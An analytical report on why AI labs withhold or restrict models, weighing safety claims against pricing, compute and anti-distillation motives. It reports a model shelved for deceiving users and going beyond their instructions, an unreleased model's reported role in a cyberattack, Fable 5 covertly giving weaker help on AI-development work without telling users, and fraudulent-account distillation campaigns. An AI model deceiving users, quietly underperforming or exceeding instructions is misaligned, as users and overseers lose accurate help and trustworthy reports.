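# Why AI labs hold back powerful models: reputation, revenue and responsibility

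## What does it mean for an AI lab to hold a model back?

A frontier lab is a company that trains some of the world's most capable AI models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These companies usually start selling a new model soon after they finish it, because training is expensive and a rival's model can overtake theirs within months. Occasionally a lab withholds a finished model from the public, or lets only a few organisations use it, and gives safety as the reason. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, which could write passable news stories. Anthropic did it in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at breaking into software, and OpenAI did it again that September with GPT-6.1 Astra, which had shown a tendency to deceive.

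In this report, restraint means any decision by a lab to delay, limit or cancel the release of a model it could have released, whatever the motive. This includes withholding a model to sell it at a high price, as well as losing money to prevent a crime.

### How a model reaches its users

In a general release, the lab makes a model available to anyone who signs up and pays. The model stays on computers that the lab owns or rents. Customers send text and get text back, and the lab charges by the token, a unit of text that is often a word or part of one. Because the lab controls the computers that handle every request, it can screen requests, bar a customer or switch the model off.

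In a restricted release, the developer gives the model only to organisations it has chosen or vetted. These organisations are privileged customers, because they have the model while others willing to pay for it do not.

An open-weights release is the furthest from holding a model back. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone with a copy of them has the model. When OpenAI was preparing such a release in 2025, The Decoder explained that outside developers could run the model on their own machines and that competing cloud companies could host it. OpenAI then postponed the release over safety concerns. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," as quoted in The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*.

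Safeguards are the filters and training that make a model refuse dangerous requests or pass them to a weaker model. They work best when the lab runs the model itself, because someone who has downloaded the weights can remove the filters and try to train away the refusals.

### Why finding flaws serves both sides

Most of the 2026 cases concern models' skill at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. All large programs contain mistakes, and some of these are vulnerabilities, which an outsider can use to crash the machine, read its data or take it over. Someone hunting for vulnerabilities reads the code, guesses where the programmer's assumptions might fail, and feeds the program an input that tests the guess. Attackers and defenders both do this work. A defender then writes a patch to correct the code. An attacker writes an exploit, which is a working method of attack, but defenders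 often need one too, to prove that a flaw matters.

In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the post announcing Mythos Preview's restricted release, Anthropic described several security flaws the model had found. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, to give an ordinary user complete control of a machine. Linux's maintainers could use this work to fix the flaws, but an intruder could have used it, unchanged, to take over machines.

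A software flaw remains dangerous after a patch is published, because many users install the patch late and attackers can study it to find the flaw. In Anthropic's testing, a Mythos model took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already public Windows flaw, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*.

Filtering harmful requests is difficult because a bank's engineer and a thief might both ask the model, in the same words, to look for weaknesses in the same login page. Restricted release is based on screening the users instead.

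### Forms of restraint

The simplest way to hold a model back is to delay it. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that its coming model, GPT-6 Astra, had "critical" cyber capabilities. It expanded its safety tests and paused internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), "critical" would mean that Astra, given the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Under OpenAI's written safety rules, the *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model at the lower "High" level until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development. An internal advisory group recommends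 safeguards, but the company's leaders may reject its advice.

In a staged release, a lab releases a model in steps. It can publish smaller versions before larger ones, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, or give some users access before others. OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations in a programme called Daybreak Access, and paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers were due to get access within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

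A lab can limit a model to vetted organisations, as with Mythos Preview, or release it generally and give vetted organisations additional access. OpenAI sold Astra widely but kept its most advanced cybersecurity features for a small group of testers, a plan Axios described in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

A lab can also sell the public a weakened version of a model. Anthropic (2026) explained in a joint system card, the technical and safety report released with a model, that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are two configurations of the same model. Requests to Fable 5 pass through classifiers, programs that flag requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one). *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, an article in the newsletter The Batch,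 reports that the system either refuses a flagged request or passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and shows the user a notice when it does the latter. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch, so some legitimate scientific and security work would also go to the older model.

A lab that restricts a model to internal use lets its own staff work with it but keeps it from customers. This removes the risk of misuse by outsiders, but the model itself could still do damage. Fortune (2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model, which the company has not named, played a key role in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI has since deactivated the model.

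It can be hard to tell whether a lab has cancelled a model or delayed it. When OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, some outlets wrote that it had scrapped the model, while NPR called the decision a delay in its headline, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). Both descriptions are partly right, because OpenAI gave up this version but said it would keep building later versions of GPT-6 from the same base model, as Jackson (2026) notes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*.

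### Chronology

- 14 February 2019: OpenAI announced GPT-2 and published only a small version, citing the danger that people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk.
- May and August 2019: OpenAI published two larger versions.
- 5 November 2019: OpenAI published the weights of the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters.
- 24 February 2026: Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. A 24-hour review came first, to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems. Anthropic had never held such a review before, according to its *System Card* (2026) for the model.
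- 7 April 2026: Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, a programme "to secure the world's most critical software". Anthropic named 12 launch partners, counting itself. The other 11 were three companies that sell cloud computing (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), four that design chips or devices (Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA), the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. The terms restricted partners to cybersecurity work, and Anthropic offered usage credits to cover much of the early cost.
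- 2 June 2026: Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries, as it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The new group brought in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. For most partners, Anthropic estimated, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.
- 9 June 2026: Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general release and gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, to organisations that already had Mythos Preview.
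- 12 June 2026: The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled the models for every customer in order to comply, and explained why in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). This was a government order and does not count as restraint by the lab.
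- 3 September 2026: OpenAI began the staged release of GPT-6 Astra, 27 days after news of the slowdown.
- 28 September 2026: OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking back, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*.
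- 6 October 2026: Anthropic opened a three-tier access programme for security professionals and announced that Glasswing's members would move into its Specialized Access tier. By then the restricted model was Claude Mythos 5.1.

### The reason Anthropic gave

A stewardship claim is a lab's statement that it limits a model for the public's safety. Anthropic made this claim about Mythos Preview in two documents on the same day. In the system card, it attributed the decision "largely" to the model's cybersecurity skills. Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers on its own, and if everyone had it, both attackers and defenders would work faster.

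In the launch post, Anthropic also said it expected such capabilities to spread before long, possibly to developers less committed to safety. It wanted the maintainers of important software to find and fix its flaws first. A defender-first window is a period in which selected defenders have a model before the public does. Anthropic did not plan to ever release Mythos Preview itself to the general public, but it hoped to offer models of the same class to everyone once it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs.

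Anthropic's June forecast that many other companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months has held up reasonably well. Three months later, OpenAI released Astra and said it surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models, as Semafor reported in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). That is only one company, but Anthropic's lead was clearly going to be short.

Anthropic's statements about safeguards are harder to reconcile with the release date. On 2 June it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for a general release, but Fable 5 was on sale seven days later. Part of the explanation may be that Anthropic wanted safeguards "both strong and precise enough" and launched Fable 5 before they were precise enough, as its filters block legitimate work as well as dangerous work. Even so, the June post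 would have led readers to expect a longer wait.

Anthropic states in a footnote to the system card that its decision to withhold Mythos Preview did not stem from the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. In the same document, the company judged catastrophic risks from the model to be low and called it the best-aligned model it had trained, meaning roughly that it was the most likely to behave as intended. So Anthropic went further than its own rules required, which a defender of the company can fairly count in its favour. It also means that no published rule set when the restriction would end or who should have access until then.

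Anthropic feared that people might misuse a model that mostly behaved well, and choosing who can use the model is a sensible response to that risk. OpenAI worried instead that GPT-6.1 Astra itself would deceive its users and overstep their instructions. Vetting users doesn't solve that problem, because the model could behave the same way with a carefully vetted bank.

Both decisions raised suspicions of a commercial motive. The Batch's article *Behold Mythos!* mentions observers who saw Anthropic's emphasis on safety as an effort to persuade the market that it had the most powerful technology, though The Batch itself thought the split between a restricted and a public version was reasonable. Jackson expected people to say that OpenAI had scrapped its model to excite investors. He answered that many people who work on AI sincerely believe in the dangers, and that investors had lately reacted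 badly to talk of unsafe models.

A lab can sincerely hold a model back to protect the public and still profit from the decision. Project Glasswing kept a powerful hacking tool away from criminals, and it also made Anthropic the only supplier of something Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase wanted. It is therefore unclear what an outsider should conclude from such a decision.

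## How does a lab make money from a model that few customers can buy?

Anthropic charged the members of Project Glasswing five times as much per token for Claude Mythos Preview as it charged the public for Claude Opus 4.6, its best publicly available model in April 2026. Charging a few customers this much probably brought Anthropic little money directly. Any larger gains came from what the restriction let the company do with its other customers and its chips.

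### What restricted models cost

Labs charge separately for input tokens, which the customer sends, and output tokens, which the model writes, and quote both prices per million tokens. The prices below come from the companies' own pages, including Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* and *Claude Mythos 5.2* and OpenAI's price list for developers. The last column shows the cost of a hypothetical job in which a model reads 2 million tokens of code and writes 200,000 tokens about it.

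| Model | Who can buy it | Input | Output | Imaginary job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anyone | $5 | $25 | $15 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Glasswing members | $25 | $125 | $75 |
| Claude Fable 5 (June) | Anyone | $10 | $50 | $30 |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June) | Vetted organisations | $10 | $50 | $30 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (November) | Vetted organisations | $8 | $40 | $24 |
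| GPT-6 Astra | Anyone | $10 | $50 | $30 |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Vetted organisations | $20 | $100 | $60 |
| GPT-6 Rosalind | Vetted organisations | $15 | $75 | $45 |

The price of Anthropic's restricted model fell by 60 percent in two months, and by November it was down 68 percent. Lower running costs and competition may each explain part of the drop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May that other AI companies were about three months behind Anthropic, according to American Banker's *Mythos is 'very high risk'*. A lab with no rivals can charge as much as its customers will pay, but only until rivals arrive. OpenAI now charges the same price for GPT-6 Astra that Anthropic charged for Fable 5 at its launch.

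The price of a token is a poor guide to the price of finished work, because a better model may need fewer tokens to do it. Digital Today cited a British organisation that had tested Anthropic's models. The organisation put Mythos at six times the price of Opus per token, slightly more than the published prices imply, but thought customers might end up paying only about twice as much for the finished work. Amodei also said that Anthropic had found about 30 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser with its previous model and almost 300 with Mythos. A company worried about its own code might consider that improvement worth paying five times as much for.

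### Selling a weakened version

Versioning means selling versions of one product at different prices to different groups of customers. Publishers do it when they bring out a hardback a year before the paperback, so the keenest readers pay more and everyone else waits. Mythos Preview and Fable 5 came out on a similar schedule, two months apart.

Sometimes the cheaper version costs just as much to make, because the manufacturer builds the full product and then disables part of it. *Damaged Goods* (Deneckere and McAfee, 1996) describes many cases of this and argues that it can be a Pareto improvement, which makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. *Pricing Damaged Goods* (McAfee, 2007) gives the example of Sharp, which hid a control on one of its DVD players. This let Sharp sell two quite different sets of features while keeping the savings from making the players in bulk.

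Weakening a product can help the people who buy it. Suppose, for example, that a lab has two possible customers. A security company would pay up to $100 for the full model, but only $40 for a version that refuses hacking work. A web-design firm would pay $30 for the full model and $28 for the filtered one, since it rarely asks for anything the filters block. If the lab sells only the full model, it does best to charge $100 and lose the design firm, because charging $30 would bring in only $60 from both.

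Now the lab adds the filtered version at $28. The security company could buy that instead and come out $12 ahead, so the lab has to cut the full model's price from $100 to $88 to keep the company buying it. The design firm, which had no model before, buys the filtered version, and the lab's revenue rises from $100 to $116.

Selling a damaged version is profitable only if the damage hurts some customers much more than others. Suppose the filters had halved the model's value to everybody, to $50 for the security company and $15 for the design firm. The lab would have to sell the filtered version at $15 and could then charge no more than $65 for the full one. It would earn $80 in total, less than the $100 it could earn by selling only to the security company. McAfee proved more generally that whether a damaged version is profitable depends on its value relative to the full product, and that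 it is not profitable when this proportion is the same for every customer.

Fable meets McAfee's condition very well. It is nearly as good as Mythos for ordinary work. On one test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic reports 74.6 percent for Fable 5.2 and 75.3 percent for Mythos 5.2, and attributes the gap to the safeguards. But the safeguards remove most of the model's value to someone who breaks into software for a living. A lab trying only to prevent cyberattacks and a lab trying only to make money would both want a filter that blocks dangerous work and leaves everything else alone, so outsiders can infer almost nothing about a lab's motive from the filter's design.

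A lab that used the filters to sort its customers by wealth would charge extra for the unfiltered model. Anthropic charged the same $10 and $50 for the filtered and unfiltered models, so it has not put a premium on removing safeguards, at least not in the price per token. It does charge more for speed, and a faster Mythos 5.2 costs exactly twice as much as the standard one.

Whether customers gain from a damaged version also depends on what the lab would have done without it. If the example had five design firms instead of one, a lab with a single version would sell the full model to everybody at $30 and collect $180. Selling two versions brings in $228, so the lab prefers that, but the security company then pays $88 instead of $30 for the full model, and the design firms get a worse model at almost the same price. If Anthropic would otherwise have sold the full Mythos to everyone in June,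 Fable was a loss to the public. But the company had refused for two months to sell any model of that class, so it seems more likely that without Fable it would have kept refusing.

One of Fable 5's limits doesn't fit the economics of versioning. Fortune (2026) reported that at launch the model deliberately gave weaker help with some work on developing large AI models and did not tell the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Customers who don't know that a product has been weakened have no reason to pay for a better one, so the limit must have had another purpose. The natural guess is protection against competitors.

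### What the credits buy

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Glasswing's members and other participants in the preview. Their usage is billed at the full price, and Anthropic covers the bill until the credits run out. At Mythos Preview's prices, $100 million would pay for about 1.3 million runs of the imaginary job in the table. Split evenly among the roughly 50 organisations that had access in April, it would come to about $2 million each.

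This spares users the argument about budgets. A security team can run the model on its oldest code without first persuading the finance department that it will find anything. A maintainer of free software can use a model they couldn't otherwise afford. Because usage is still metered, users have little reason to waste tokens, as they might if the model were free.

Anthropic provides the credits as computing time, so they cost it less than their face value. If running the model costs 40 cents for every dollar of list price (an invented figure, since Anthropic's true costs are private), the $100 million in credits costs the company $40 million. In return, it gets customers who have built the model into their routines. By the time the credits run out, their engineers have written tools around Mythos, and their managers have a list of the flaws it found and a record of what the work would have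 cost, which help sell the model far better than a brochure would.

How much this is worth depends on how hard it is for customers to leave. In *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Emily Chang of Bloomberg suggested to Amodei that a developer can switch from Claude to a competitor in an afternoon. He conceded "some amount of inertia" but said that Anthropic had never relied on it and that the quality of the model mattered most. He has an interest in saying so, but the fall in Mythos' price is at least consistent with customers being able to switch.

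The revenue from Glasswing is unknown. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, but the headline numbers cover the whole company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. If Glasswing's members had used up their $100 million and then bought the same amount again with their own money, all in one quarter, their spending would have been about 0.6 percent of Anthropic's revenue. They may have bought far more, but they would have needed to buy many times that amount for the programme to matter much to the accounts.

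The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* credits Mythos with some of the company's recent growth, but much of that growth came before Anthropic announced the model. Its annual revenue run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion by 6 April, the day before the announcement of Mythos Preview. By May it had passed $47 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*. If Mythos contributed to that later rise, it did so mainly by attracting customers to models they were allowed to buy.

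### OpenAI's restricted products

OpenAI has gone further than Anthropic in turning restricted access into a line of products. Nine days after the Mythos announcement, it introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, for approved business customers in the United States. To qualify, an organisation had to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and confine the model to approved users in a secure system. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, a paid subscription alone isn't enough to get access. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) names Amgen, Moderna and Thermo Fisher Scientific among the customers, and lists the consulting firms McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group and Bain as partners who help organisations find uses for the model.

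OpenAI raised the price of Rosalind in steps. During the preview, using it didn't count against a customer's credits or tokens, The Decoder reported. OpenAI ended the preview in September, opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide, and set a price of $5 and $25 for approved internal research from 5 October. The newer GPT-6 Rosalind costs three times as much, though OpenAI still lists the older versions at the lower price. In its rates for business users of ChatGPT, OpenAI describes the pricing of GPT-6 Rosalind Research as promotional until at least the end of 2026, so the current price may not be final. Anthropic also gave chosen customers free credits before charging them, but its price later fell.

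OpenAI sells GPT-6 Cyber for security work through its trusted-access programme, Daybreak. It costs twice as much per token as GPT-6 Astra and two and a half times as much as Mythos 5.2. If GPT-6 Cyber costs about the same to run as Astra, this is classic versioning, in which customers with the most to gain from the dangerous abilities pay extra for them. The premium might also cover real expenses, such as vetting customers and monitoring how they use the model. OpenAI has not published its costs, so we can't tell from the premium which explanation is right, but Anthropic also vets its customers and has not charged a premium.

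OpenAI also requires approval for a version of Astra configured for legal work, which costs the same as ordinary Astra. There may be good professional reasons for requiring approval, but few people would think of a legal assistant as dangerous. Vetted access seems to have become a normal way to sell specialised models to businesses.

### The opportunity cost of compute

A lab can profit from restricting a model even if its chosen customers pay nothing extra, because the restriction leaves more chips free to run other models. Ben Thompson, who writes about the technology business, made this argument in Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* the week after the Mythos announcement.

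Thompson distinguishes marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, from opportunity cost. For AI, the marginal cost is mostly electricity, which costs little compared with the chips, so a company that owns chips will always keep them busy. The opportunity cost is what the company could have earned by using those chips for something else. Thompson's example is Microsoft, which disappointed investors with the growth of Azure, its cloud-computing business. Amy Hood, its finance chief, said growth would have been above 40 percent if the company had given Azure all its new chips instead of reserving many for its own products and researchers.

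The same reasoning applies to a lab with two models, one small and one large. Suppose the small model earns $25 per unit of compute, and the large model needs 4 units to do a job. Enterprises will pay $125 for that job, or $31.25 per unit, which is more than the small model earns. Other users will pay only $50, or $12.50 per unit, which is half of what the lab would earn by running the small model on the same chips.

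With 100 units of compute and enough demand for the small model to use them all, this lab earns $2,500 if it sells only the small model. If enterprises buy ten jobs from the large model, those jobs use 40 units and bring in $1,250. The other 60 units earn $1,500 from the small model, for a total of $2,750. If the lab then sells ten more large-model jobs to other users at $50 each, it gains $500 but loses the $1,000 the small model would have earned from another 40 units, so the total drops to $2,250. It would drop to $1,500 if the enterprises found out about the $50 price and insisted on paying it too.

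So the lab makes the most money by restricting the large model to enterprises, even though the example doesn't assume that the model is dangerous. This result depends on a shortage. If the lab had 40 idle units, the extra $500 would be pure gain and the restriction would lose money, as long as the lab could still charge enterprises more.

Thompson thought that Anthropic was in the position of the first lab. It was already short of compute for its existing models, and many users pay a flat monthly subscription, so a heavy user of a large model can cost the company a lot without bringing in more revenue. He also thought that limiting access to Mythos would protect Anthropic's prices by making distillation harder. He supported using Mythos to find and fix bugs before attackers could, and he did not accuse the company of inventing the danger. He argued that if this model wasn't a serious threat,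 a later one would be.

Scarce compute is a reason to charge a high price, but not by itself a reason to restrict who can buy. In the example, the lab could offer the large model to anyone at $125, and the users who valued it at $50 wouldn't buy it. Anthropic could have done the same in April by selling Mythos Preview to anyone at $25 and $125 and leaving it out of subscriptions. A mid-sized bank that could afford those prices but wasn't invited to join Glasswing would have been a profitable customer. Compute can explain why Anthropic didn't offer Mythos to its $20-a-month subscribers, but it explains why Anthropic turned away that bank only if Glasswing's members were already using all the capacity Anthropic could spare.

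A lab can also make money from a restricted model by building it into another product. Anthropic now runs its Claude Security product on Mythos 5.2. Thompson expects Anthropic and OpenAI to sell more products that compete directly with other software companies, and says this would fit well with keeping their best models off the open market.

### Did a shortage of compute keep Mythos back?

Anthropic was short of compute in the spring of 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* describes paying customers running into usage limits and outages, and a company that scheduled its training around peak hours to save money. When Anthropic capped usage at busy times, OpenAI promised to double its own limits. Amodei had been wary of buying too much capacity because a lab has to commit to it before knowing demand, and a bad overestimate could bankrupt the company.

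The best evidence that this affected Mythos is a draft blog post that Anthropic accidentally made public in March, before it announced the model. In passages quoted by The Information, Anthropic described "a large, compute-intensive model" that was very expensive to serve, and said it would have to make the model "much more efficient before any general release." Anthropic wrote this before anyone had accused it of using safety as a cover, so it wasn't responding to that accusation. The draft shows that in March the company considered cost a sufficient reason not to sell Mythos to everyone, though it doesn't show that cost was the only obstacle, or even the main one.

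OpenAI made the accusation in a memo to its investors. Tae Kim, a journalist who reviewed the memo, reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that the company sent it the day after the Mythos announcement, under the subject line "Compute is the ballgame." Labs measure data centres by the electricity they draw, and OpenAI put its own capacity in 2025 at 1.9 gigawatts and estimated Anthropic's at 1.4. It expected Anthropic to reach 7 or 8 gigawatts by the end of 2027 and said its own growth was "materially ahead and widening." OpenAI was defending a very expensive building programme to the people paying for it, so it had an interest in portraying Anthropic as too short of chips to release its best model.

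The memo adds nothing new about Mythos itself. According to Ghaffary's Bloomberg story, *OpenAI tells investors it has computing advantage over Anthropic*, OpenAI cited a report by Ben Thompson suggesting that compute constraints may have influenced the limited release. Thompson's essay on opportunity cost came out the following week, so the memo must have relied on something he wrote earlier. The essay in turn quotes Bloomberg's story about the memo. The memo, the story and the essay therefore all rely on one analyst's inference for this claim. The inference was reasonable, and the leaked draft supports it better than the memo does.

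Amodei's denial is narrower than it sounds, because it addressed only whether there was enough computing power for the government and private companies to use Mythos simultaneously to find all the vulnerabilities in their software. On a panel with Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorganChase, at an Anthropic event in New York in May, he called this concern "a straight misconception." He said Mythos used "a very tiny fraction" of Anthropic's compute and that increasing that amount by three or ten times would be no issue.

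A model that only a few dozen organisations may use should take up a tiny fraction of a lab's compute. That is weak evidence of what would have happened if millions of people had been able to use it, so Amodei and Thompson can both be right. But the statement does matter for the size of Glasswing, because if Anthropic could easily have run ten times as much Mythos, it had enough compute to include the mid-sized bank and was keeping it out for some other reason.

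Amodei explained the shortage more fully in his June interview with Chang. Anthropic had planned for its compute to grow tenfold in a year, but its revenue more than tripled in the first quarter alone, a pace that would mean roughly eightyfold growth over a year. He did not accept that the company had bought too little "by any reasonable standard," and said that a lab with real demand could find more capacity within a month or two. Parekh recounts in *Anthropic's AI Compute Constraints throttling growth* that Anthropic had agreed in May to take the entire capacity of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX.

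Fable 5 went on general sale the month after that deal, at 40 percent of Mythos Preview's price. This would make sense if Anthropic had been waiting for more chips and a cheaper model, but equally if it had been waiting for its safeguards. The subscription terms are more informative. Pro, Max and Team subscribers got Fable 5 at no extra cost only until 22 June, after which they had to buy usage credits. Anthropic evidently did worry, as Thompson had supposed, about flat-rate customers using a large model without limit, so it charged them for what they used.

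By then a shortage of compute could no longer explain why Anthropic kept Mythos restricted. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model as Fable 5 and had the same price, so an hour of Mythos should have cost Anthropic about as much to provide as an hour of Fable, which anyone with a credit card could buy. The shortage explains at most the two months between April and June, and Anthropic has continued to vet Mythos buyers since then.

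## How does restricting a model protect a lab from competitors?

A rival lab can buy access to a model like any other customer and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. This gives Anthropic a reason to be selective about its customers even when it has spare chips. Within a day of the Mythos Preview announcement, Ben Thompson listed preventing distillation among several motives for restricting the model, according to *Anthropic's New Model, The Mythos Wolf, Glasswing and Alignment* (2026), a set of notes on his article.

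### How distillation works

Distillation trains a cheaper model, the student, on the outputs of a strong model, the teacher. Suppose a company wants its student to get better at fixing bugs. It collects 100,000 broken programs and asks the teacher to repair each one and show its working. It runs the repaired programs, discards those that still fail, and trains the student on the remaining solutions. At each point in a solution, the student predicts the next token, and training adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's token a little more likely. After enough examples, the student tends to approach a new bug as the teacher would.

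The teacher model can also score the student's attempts in reinforcement learning, where a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that scored well. A strong model can score those attempts far faster than people can, and it can also invent the tasks.

Distillation is cheap because the student's developer skips many of the experiments that the teacher's developer had to pay for. Labs routinely distil their own models to make smaller versions for customers, but they object when competitors distil those models. Anthropic's terms, for example, forbid using Claude to develop competing models.

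In Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, Thompson explains that Anthropic and OpenAI have together lost tens of billions of dollars building leading models, while other developers, mostly Chinese, distil those models after release and publish the results as open weights. If these free models become good enough, the labs may never earn back what they spent. They are already close. On 1 September 2026, less than three months after Fable 5's launch, an open-weight model scored two points below it on a widely used index of AI ability, at 30 percent of the price, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

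### Anthropic's accusation against three Chinese labs

In February 2026, six weeks before it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of distilling Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek.

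Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the labs went through resellers. These resellers run large networks of fraudulent accounts, some on Anthropic's service and some on cloud platforms that offer Claude. When Anthropic bans an account, the reseller replaces it. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers to make them harder to spot.

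Anthropic can learn very little from a single request, since plenty of people ask Claude to act as an expert data analyst. Tens of thousands of variations on that request look suspicious when they come from hundreds of accounts and all exercise the same narrow skill. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and synchronized their traffic. Some of its requests asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, which is useful for training another model to reason. Anthropic caught MiniMax while its campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

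Anthropic says it identified the labs with high confidence, using internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies. The post describes this evidence but doesn't reproduce it, so outsiders have to take much of the attribution on trust. None of the three labs had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusation. OpenAI made a similar complaint to a committee of the US House of Representatives, saying that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to harvest its models' outputs, Just Security reports. Both companies compete with the labs they accused, and Fortune (2026) pointed out that the line between this sort of copying and standard industry practice is blurry.

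There is weaker evidence for how much the copying mattered. Anthropic wrote that the Chinese labs' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, and used this to argue for limits on chip exports to China, a policy it already supported. But DeepSeek accounted for under 1 percent of the exchanges, and Anthropic gave no measure of how much any of the three labs' models had improved.

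### What vetting changes

A high price would do little to stop a distiller. If each of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges had used 1,000 input and 1,000 output tokens (an invented figure), the campaign would have cost $390,000 at the price of Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.95 million at the price of Mythos Preview, and a company that trains large models can afford either amount.

Knowing the customers helps much more. About 50 organisations, including JPMorganChase, had Mythos Preview in April, and a distiller couldn't replace a closed account by signing up under an invented name. Sixteen million exchanges average fewer than 700 per account across 24,000 accounts, but 320,000 per organisation across 50. A big company checking all its code might legitimately send that many, but Anthropic could phone and ask. A rival would need stolen credentials or an accomplice inside one of the partners, and its requests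 would have to look like security work, the only use that Glasswing's terms allow.

Vetting protects only the abilities a lab doesn't sell openly, though. The Chinese labs mainly wanted Claude's skill at coding, using tools and reasoning through long tasks, and anyone outside China could still buy Opus, which was good at all three. In June, Fable 5 made most of Mythos' ability in those areas generally available too.

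For Fable, Anthropic relied on its distillation classifier. When the classifier catches a distiller's requests, the distiller gets either a refusal or training data from a weaker model, Opus 4.8.

Since June, the restriction on Mythos has therefore mainly protected the abilities that Fable's other filters withhold, above all hacking. Anthropic's interests here are hard to separate from the public's, because a competitor that distilled those abilities and published the weights would take away one of Anthropic's selling points and give the abilities to any criminal with enough computing power.

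### The hidden limit in Fable 5

The hidden limit on Fable 5's help with AI development targeted people building rival models. Anthropic disclosed it on page 13 of a 319-page system card. It covered work such as building systems for the first and longest stage of training, linking many chips for a training run, and designing AI chips. It affected 0.03 percent of traffic, which Anthropic expected to come mostly from fewer than one organisation in a thousand.

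Stratechery reproduces the original passage, which Anthropic has since replaced. Fable would have answered these requests instead of passing them to Opus. Anthropic's methods included altering the user's prompt, pushing the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, and fine-tuning a small part of the model to perform worse at this work. Users would have received an answer that looked helpful, with no sign that Fable could have given a better one.

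Anthropic gave safety as its reason. It was worried about "accelerating other AI developers in building powerful AI systems" that might be as risky as its own and less well protected, though it said it was unsure how severe the danger was. It also argued that a technical barrier would avoid helping the developers most willing to break its terms.

Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called the covert loss of access "appalling" (Goldman, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, 2026). Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, wrote that this "secret sabotage" greatly strengthened the argument that labs had hyped AI safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that the limit would hold back people using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

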